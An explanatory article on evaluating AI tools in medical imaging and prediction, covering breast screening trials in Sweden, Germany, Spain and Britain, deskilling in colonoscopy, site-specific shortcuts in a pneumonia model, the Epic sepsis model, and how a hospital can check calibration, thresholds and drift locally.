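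Interval cancers also provide a partial check on what everyone missed at screening. Doctors diagnose them between two screening rounds, after the last mammogram led to no diagnosis. Some were visible on that mammogram but readers overlooked them, while others were hidden by dense tissue or grew later. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and that their rate is a key measure of a programme's quality. They are also common. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening with two readers found only 70% to 72% of cancers.

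### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial, Sweden's screening programme randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara. Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks while they read, so they did not have to commit to their own reading first.

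Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
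|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, the detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. With all the women included, screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

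For most women in the AI group, one radiologist alone had to settle any disagreement with the software. Experiments suggest that a radiologist in this position will miss some cancers that the software fails to mark. The totals already include any such mistakes by the Swedish radiologists, and the AI group still did at least as well as the women whose scans had two readers, which is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole.

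The trial is much weaker evidence about what a radiologist should do with a particular mark. Suppose the marks led radiologists to 50 cancers they would have missed, but the radiologists wrongly dismissed marks on 10 others. The AI group would have 50 more cancers detected, and the totals wouldn't show that it could have had 60 more. The trial also tested the sorting of scans and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

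Most of the AI group's improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a minority from its lower rate of interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

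Adding the two kinds of cancer gives about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the double-reading group. Random assignment should have made these totals nearly equal. Some women in the double-reading group may have had cancers that nobody had found yet, in which case double reading was less sensitive than 73.8%. Screening in the AI group may also have detected more cancers that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Chance may have contributed as well.

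*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only their invasiveness supports this, because a cancer that would never have caused harm would probably also be small and not have spread to the lymph nodes.

### The reported 12% reduction in interval cancers

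The rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women is 12% lower than 1.76, and many accounts of the trial call this a reduction. The position paper notes that the difference was not statistically significant, but still cites it as one of the results confirming AI's role in screening. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, simply says that the Swedish study found a reduction in interval cancers.

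With about 53,000 women in each group, the interval cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio between the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two arrangements were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about 41% of such trials (p = 0.41).

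MASAI was designed to test for non-inferiority, meaning that a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers had set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside the margin, so the trial succeeded. A programme that adopts the Swedish arrangement is therefore unlikely to cause a large increase in interval cancers. In absolute terms, an 18% increase would mean about 32 more per 100,000 women, and a 35% reduction would mean about 62 fewer.

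At these rates, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. That is about eleven times the size of MASAI's groups.

Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the AI group: invasive cancers (75 against 89), cancers larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), and cancers outside the least aggressive subtype (43 against 59). They present them as descriptive. The three comparisons are not independent evidence, because they classify the same interval cancers, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

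### Counting disagreements in Germany

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, recorded what happened when radiologists and software disagreed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software came from Vara, a company that employs some of the paper's authors.

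The software tagged a little over half of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the examinations it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these without seeing any marks. If she judged one unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspected cancer, and she had to accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI or their old one, so women were not randomly assigned to groups. Before choosing, radiologists could see which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some read these examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to the old one for the rest. The old viewer had a better zoom, and discussing a suspicious scan was easier when everyone had used the same software. As a result, scans with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI.

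Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read them and how often the software had tagged them as normal. The correction changes the results a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
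| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers (interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled no more women. Before correction, they had recalled about 16% more women, so the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the weights used in the correction.

The researchers tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. The estimate of 0.8% is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the main result could remain. The correction also only distinguishes examinations tagged as normal from all others, so it would not fully correct the estimate if radiologists moved the most suspicious untagged scans to the old viewer.

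More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct that may never become invasive. The detection rate for these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those in situ.

The counts of disagreements are more useful to an individual radiologist than these totals:

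| Examinations in the AI group | Software highly suspicious, radiologist not | Software normal, but sent to a consensus conference |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 | not applicable |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 38% | 1% |

Radiologists should take safety-net alerts very seriously, because at least 9% of the women whose scans triggered one had cancer, compared with 0.6% of all the women screened. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts. That may be a slight overstatement, because the other radiologist could have caught some of them, but 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated total gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

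Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, but the study can't yet show how often they were right, because the women concerned usually had no further tests. This selective labels problem also affects research on judges. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years and count later cancers. Until then, the data support looking again whenever an alert appears, but don't show that radiologists should accept every one.

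Overriding a normal tag seldom helped. Along with the 20 cancers, the overrides led to 1,885 recalls of women without cancer, or about 94 for each cancer, compared with about six across the whole study. But six is an average, and even without AI, the least suspicious scans that radiologists recall yield fewer cancers than average. A programme would have to decide whether finding 20 cancers justifies that many false alarms, weighing the harms as it would for any follow-up threshold.

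The normal tags may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 in the group without AI, where no one reading the scans used the viewer with the tags. At the higher rate, the AI group would have had about 36 such cancers instead of 20. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans with neither tag nor alert. The two groups had only 45 such cancers in total, and radiologists chose their own viewer, so chance or selection could explain the difference in detection. If the tags did cause it, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of them, far fewer than the safety net helped them find.

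### Letting the model clear scans alone

If the radiologists almost never find cancer on scans tagged as normal, a programme might stop having them read those scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if PRAIM had done this, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read.

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested such a procedure on new patients. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on two procedures applied to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the Transpara software cleared the examinations it rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The software cleared the 19,917 examinations that scored 1 to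 7, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. Standard reading continued in parallel, so the women also had the protection of two human readers.

The AI procedure found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. The trial allowed a relative increase of at most 5%, so the procedure failed the non-inferiority test for recalls, although Allegretto's news report says it passed.

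Clearing scans without reading them can only lose cancers, so the procedure's gain in detection must have come from the AI-supported reading of the other scans. Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed, and 11 of these were on scans the software had cleared. A programme that cleared the same scans but read the rest without AI support would have lost about 11 of its 198 cancers, or 5.6%. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices, so the loss may be smaller with ordinary mammograms.

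Larger sets of past scans suggest a smaller loss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had detected, but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Clearing these scans would not have caused the interval cancers to be missed, since two radiologists had already missed them. Still, about one in 1,000 women in the low-scoring group had a cancer that was found at that screening or appeared before the next one.

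AITIC can't compare interval cancers between its two procedures. If either procedure found a cancer, the woman received treatment, so any later interval cancer was one that both had missed. A trial would need separate groups of women, as in MASAI, to show whether letting AI clear scans alone leads to more interval cancers.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, estimated how AI would perform as the only reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more than two radiologists. Radiologists still read every scan in this study too. The review calculates an average effect across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital deciding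 whether to stop reading low-risk scans would learn little from an average that includes studies in which radiologists read them all.

### The British trial

The British trial, EDITH, compares two ways of using the software with standard double reading. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's registry entry, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Chance decides which of three procedures a centre follows on each clinic day:

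- Two experts read every scan, as they do now.
- One expert reads the scan, and the software then checks it in place of the second expert.
- The software scores the scan first. One expert reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the software's result.

If the readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, the scan goes to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides. In the third procedure, scans with a very high score always go to arbitration. EDITH therefore does not let a lone radiologist overrule the software on the most suspicious scans, and at least one human reads every scan.

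The researchers will regard detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, a figure based on MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also randomly assign which company's software each centre uses, which will help separate the software's effect from the centre's. They will record how readers' behaviour varies with their experience, the software's threshold and how long they have been reading.

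The EDITH trial started late. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in 2025 that five systems would be in use from April. According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, recruitment began in Cambridge on November 23, 2026, with other centres to follow. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial* quotes one of the trial's leaders as saying the team has tested four systems for accuracy. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, because British women are screened every three years.

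### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

All these trials compare procedures over a limited period, but a radiologist who works with software for years may get worse at reading images without it. The evidence most often cited for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Software can mark possible polyps on the live video, and the doctor decides whether to remove them. A laboratory can examine the removed tissue within days.

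Trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer. Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 randomised trials with about 36,000 patients. The detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. But doctors found almost the same number of advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer (0.16 per examination with the software and 0.15 without). The benefit to patients may therefore be smaller than the increase in detection suggests.

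*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI software after a period of using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

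The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was still a fall after the researchers adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational comparison of two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study included 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Even with the software, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3%, compared with 28.4% without it in the first. Software that raises detection in trials should have produced a higher rate than in the first period if nothing else had changed. Either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors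 had become less thorough even when the software was on.

Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors who had come to rely on the marks may instead have searched less carefully on days without them. A hospital could test this by telling doctors that it was measuring their unaided performance. If their rates quickly recovered, the cause was probably reduced effort rather than lost skill. To rule out changes in patients and workload, researchers would also need to follow similar centres that did not introduce the software.

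A decline in unaided performance could also make the results of a randomised trial misleading. In Poland, doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before the software arrived. Afterwards it was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, so someone who compared only the later rates might conclude that the software had helped. EDITH could face the same problem, because each centre will use all three procedures, and the same experts may read some scans with AI and others without. Its researchers can check whether detection under standard double reading declines after a centre starts using the software.

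## Why accuracy changes between hospitals and how to check it locally

The Swedish and German screening results come from particular patients, machines and reading habits. The same software may perform better or worse at a hospital where these differ. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep learning models tested on outside data. Most performed worse on that data than on data from their original source, and in almost 25% of the studies performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The causes vary, and a hospital needs to know which one applies before it can tell whether a new threshold will fix the problem.

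### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. They tested it on new X-rays from both hospitals and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

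| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients at Mount Sinai, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that it works where it was trained and fails elsewhere. The 0.931 is misleading because no radiologist at either training hospital would have seen that accuracy in practice.

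Mixing X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia can inflate a model's AUC. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and in the mixed set nearly three quarters of those pairs match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly by identifying the hospital, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

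A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because most parts of an average NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

To find out whether models use such clues, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because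 only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model will learn to recognise the hospital when that helps it predict disease.

The same thing can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A buyer should therefore ask for the AUC within each hospital, and if possible each department, as well as the overall AUC.

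### A sepsis score and the definition of sepsis

The best-studied case of one commercial product used in many hospitals comes from outside radiology. Epic Systems, the electronic patient records supplier, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

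In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, which they call substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Part of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Timing matters too, because a warning helps little once doctors have noticed the sepsis themselves. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. The score could then rise because of her suspicion and appear to have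 predicted an infection she already suspected.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the choice of threshold can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every threshold.

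Other hospitals got quite different results with the same product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations of the first version. The tool was useful at the hospital with the highest AUC but ranked patients slightly worse than chance at the one with the lowest, and neither hospital could have predicted its own result from the other's study.

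Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic built this version around a clinical definition of sepsis and trains it on each hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at all four.

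Even after local training, scores were not interchangeable between hospitals. To find 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed to set the threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those thresholds, specificity was 83% in Michigan and 94% at Emory. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

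### Mammography software and new machines

In the third case, the image changes while the patients and the definition of disease may stay much the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model on stored images from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The model would have recalled 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. Nobody had assigned women to machines at random, so differences between the women could explain some of the gap.

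The researchers then ran the model at 12 screening sites in London in late 2023 and early 2024, without showing its results to the readers. They used thresholds chosen from images taken about eight years earlier. The model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Counting only cancers found at screening, its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. The model still ranked the women very well, but too many of their scores now fell above the threshold.

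Software on the mammography machine can have the same effect. The health service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, tried a model called Mia on past mammograms. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled nearly half of the women, whereas human readers had recalled 5%. A threshold chosen for Grampian lowered Mia's recall rate, but the rate roughly tripled on each machine after an upgrade to the machine's software. Mia itself had not changed, and the upgrade had no comparable effect on the human readers. With a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software, Mia would have recalled 13% of the women.

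A radiologist may not be able to tell from her own reading that the model will do worse on an image. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 mammograms. Each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure reduced the specificity of a combination of AI models by 4.5%, with no detectable effect on radiologists. Pressing the breast harder slightly reduced radiologists' performance but had no detectable effect on the AI.

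Mammography machines are often set up differently, even within one national programme. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* collected the settings of 498 machines, most of those in the British breast screening programme, and found a range of processing software, image settings and doses. The audit did not test any AI on the images, so it doesn't show how often these differences affect an AI's accuracy.

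### Comparing the hospital with the validation study

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that good results in one external test can't establish that a model will work where someone intends to use it. Patients and measurements vary between hospitals and change over time. A local check should therefore start by comparing the study behind the model's record with the hospital's own figures.

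The department needs to know the patients' ages, how common the disease is, and whether the patients come from wards, clinics or a screening programme. In Zech and colleagues' data, most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The department also needs the equipment's manufacturer, model, software version and processing settings, which a medical physicist can usually read from the data stored with each image.

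A difference in the purpose of the exam is easier to overlook. Testing software on healthy women at screening doesn't show how accurate it is for women who come to a clinic with a lump. Two hospitals can also use the same word for different findings. Zech and colleagues counted an X-ray from Mount Sinai as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. That choice may explain some of the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals.

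The department should also find out which patients the study left out. Epic recommends disregarding the second version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. The reported sensitivity of 60% applies to the remaining patients, so in Michigan the model gave an early warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases.

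Finally, measured accuracy depends on whether a study counts patients or predictions. In the same study, between 13% and 26% of the patients whom the model flagged during their stay developed sepsis. But the model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores came within four hours before sepsis began. A nurse who answers every alarm will see a rate closer to the second figure. Imaging studies can similarly count patients, breasts or individual spots. If a study counts only patients, a model that marks a harmless spot in a woman's left breast can get credit for finding the cancer in her right one.

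### Running the model silently

If the comparison does not rule the model out, the department can run it silently. The model processes each new scan, but nobody treating the patient sees the result. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* describes this as a step between testing on past records and using a model in care. A silent run also tests the data connections, such as whether the right images reach the software and whether the results come back in time.

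The department should take every eligible case in order, because picking instructive ones would give it too many difficult scans and rare diseases. It should also count the cases that the software can't handle, since the hospital will still need readers for them. Kelly and colleagues analysed 9,266 of the 10,878 cases in their silent run. Google's model excluded women with breast implants, for example.

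The department needs to choose the reference standard before anyone looks at the results, and the standard has to be independent of the model. One option is to count a scan as positive if the radiologist calls it positive in her final report. This is reasonable in a silent run, where she can't see the model's output, although it can't reveal disease that she misses. Once she can see the model's marks, the standard is no longer independent, because every mark she wrongly accepts will count as a success for the model.

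Wong, Currey and colleagues' study had a milder form of this problem. The second version was already sending alerts at all four health systems. A patient counted as having a suspected infection when staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could help produce the diagnosis it predicted. The effect was probably small, because a sepsis diagnosis also required signs of organ damage, and sepsis did not become more common at any of the hospitals.

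A department can avoid most of this by having colleagues read the scans without the model's output, or by waiting for biopsies and later diagnoses. Waiting can change the measured accuracy a great deal. Google's mammography model had a sensitivity of 91% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found. When they followed the women for 39 months and included cancers that appeared later, its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Both figures for the model are correct, but a hospital that compares the first with another product's 39-month figure could choose the wrong product.

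Checking only the scans on which the model and the radiologist disagree will not find cancers that both missed. An abstract by Samantha Smith and colleagues in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes an eight-month silent run of Mia in South Birmingham. The team reviewed the disagreements and the cases that both the readers and Mia had called positive, but not the cases that both had called normal. Rereading a random sample of the scans that both called normal, or following those patients for long enough, would give an estimate of how many cancers both missed.

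### What 1,000 cases can show

Suppose a department runs a lung nodule model silently on 1,000 consecutive chest CTs. A panel that hasn't seen the model's output finds 80 scans with a nodule that needs follow-up. The model marked 72 of those scans, along with 92 of the other 920.

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72 of 80 | 90% | 81% to 95% |
| Specificity | 828 of 920 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
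| Sensitivity on one scanner, if the model finds 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Sensitivity on one scanner, if the model finds 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |

These figures apply to the threshold in use, which is the one that matters to the radiologist. The sensitivity is much less certain than the specificity because only the 80 positive scans out of 1,000 count towards it. If the manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 94%, the local result is compatible with that figure but also with 82%, at which the algorithm would miss three times as many nodules.

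The panel may also have missed some nodules. If a later scan reveals six that neither the panel nor the model found, the model's sensitivity falls to 72 out of 86, or 84%.

The last two rows show how little the department can learn about a single scanner from 10 positive cases. Suppose it has eight scanners with 10 positive cases each, and the model's true sensitivity is 90% on all of them. The model has about a 7% chance of finding seven or fewer of the 10 cases on any one scanner. The chance of this happening on at least one of the eight is about 44%, so a department that switched the model off for the worst scanner would often be reacting to chance.

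A good result from a small sample can be as misleading as a bad one. If the model's true sensitivity on one scanner were only 70%, it would still find nine or ten out of ten nodules about 15% of the time. Small samples of an age group, ethnic group or type of disease have the same problem. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a breast screening programme needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup to measure the model's performance to within five percentage points. They estimate that finding that many cancers takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their silent run included 73 cancers in total.

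Small subgroups are still worth checking, because the images may show why the model failed. Finding seven of ten nodules is weak evidence by itself. But if all three missed nodules lie behind the same artefact on the new scanner, the department has a good reason not to use the model on that scanner's images until the department has more cases.

Measuring specificity and the share of scans marked takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity, because most scans are normal. With 115 normal scans from one scanner, a specificity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. A shift like the one in Grampian would show up within weeks, long before anyone could measure sensitivity on that machine.

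### Calibration intercept and slope

If the model gives probabilities, the department should also check whether they are right. The simplest test is to add them up and compare the total with the number of nodules the panel found. If the probabilities for the 1,000 scans sum to 140 and the panel found 80 nodules, the probabilities are too high on average.

A calibration plot shows which predictions are too high. The department sorts the scans by predicted probability, divides them into groups, and plots the share of positive scans in each group against the group's average prediction. If calibration is perfect, the points fall on a diagonal line. Suppose 100 scans have predictions of around 20%, and 10 of them are positive. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of positives is about 6% to 17%, so the model's 20% is very probably too high for this hospital.

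The intercept and slope summarise the plot in two numbers, which statisticians estimate by fitting this equation to the local cases:

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds given by the model

Perfect calibration means an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 1. The intercept shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.7, the true odds are about half the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 11%. Analysts often fix the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, because otherwise the intercept alone doesn't measure the overall error.

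A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, which is common in models that have fitted the quirks of their training data. For example, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, the actual chance is 75% when the model predicts 90%, and 25% when it predicts 10%. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are too cautious.

Zech and colleagues report slopes from 0.047, for a model trained at Mount Sinai and applied to the NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at the NIH and applied to Mount Sinai. Values this extreme suggest that they fitted the line to probabilities rather than log odds. If so, the slopes mostly reflect how much more pneumonia Mount Sinai recorded than the NIH, and a hospital shouldn't compare them with a slope such as 0.8 from the equation above.

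### Changing the threshold or the probabilities

The department's next step depends on which measure is off. If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, a statistician can correct each prediction with the fitted equation. If the slope is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But using a different correction for each scanner can also improve the ranking across the whole department, because a given score then indicates the same risk on every scanner.

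Many products show only a mark, and the hospital can only ask the manufacturer for a different threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how the GEMINI study did this with a later version of Mia in Grampian. The manufacturer offers six preset settings, and before the software went live, the team used past local mammograms to tune and test the ones it would use.

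Suppose a lower threshold would find four of the eight nodules the model missed, but add 60 false marks. That is an improvement only if missing a nodule is at least 15 times as bad as a false mark. The department should then confirm the figures on cases it did not use to choose the threshold, because the threshold that does best on one set of scans will usually look a little better on those scans than it really is.

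Kelly and colleagues had to change their model's threshold before they knew which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a guide. They wanted the model to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the model's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. The first readers recalled 4.7% at both, so the second service still missed the target by about three percentage points. The recall rate is an imperfect guide because a group of women with more cancer should have more recalls, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the change than before it.

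No threshold will help if the model ranks local patients badly. With an AUC of 0.47, the first version of Epic's model would have needed retraining or replacement. *From bedside to bench* lists updating the model and developing versions for particular populations as alternatives to recalibration, but a hospital that has bought a model it can't modify needs the manufacturer's help to do either.

### Watching for drift

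A model that passes the check can become less accurate later, a problem known as drift. This can happen when the hospital buys a new scanner, starts seeing different patients or changes which patients it scans. The model may also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that manufacturers regularly update their commercial mammography models, so a hospital may have tested a version it no longer uses.

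The share of scans that the model marks is the easiest thing to monitor, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. In the nodule example, the model marked 164 of 1,000 scans, or 16.4%. If the department does 1,000 scans a month and nothing changes, the monthly share will vary by chance but nearly always stay between about 13% and 20%. A month at 25% would need an explanation. For a single scanner with 100 scans a month, the range is roughly 5% to 28%, so the department would notice at once if the share tripled but could easily miss it rising by half.

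The share of scans the model marks is a poor guide to missed disease. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% and nothing else changed, the model would miss nodules in 16 more patients per 1,000 scanned, but the matching drop of 16 marked scans would be well within normal variation. Kelly and colleagues found that even with two services and about two months of data, week-to-week changes in which women were screened made drift hard to see.

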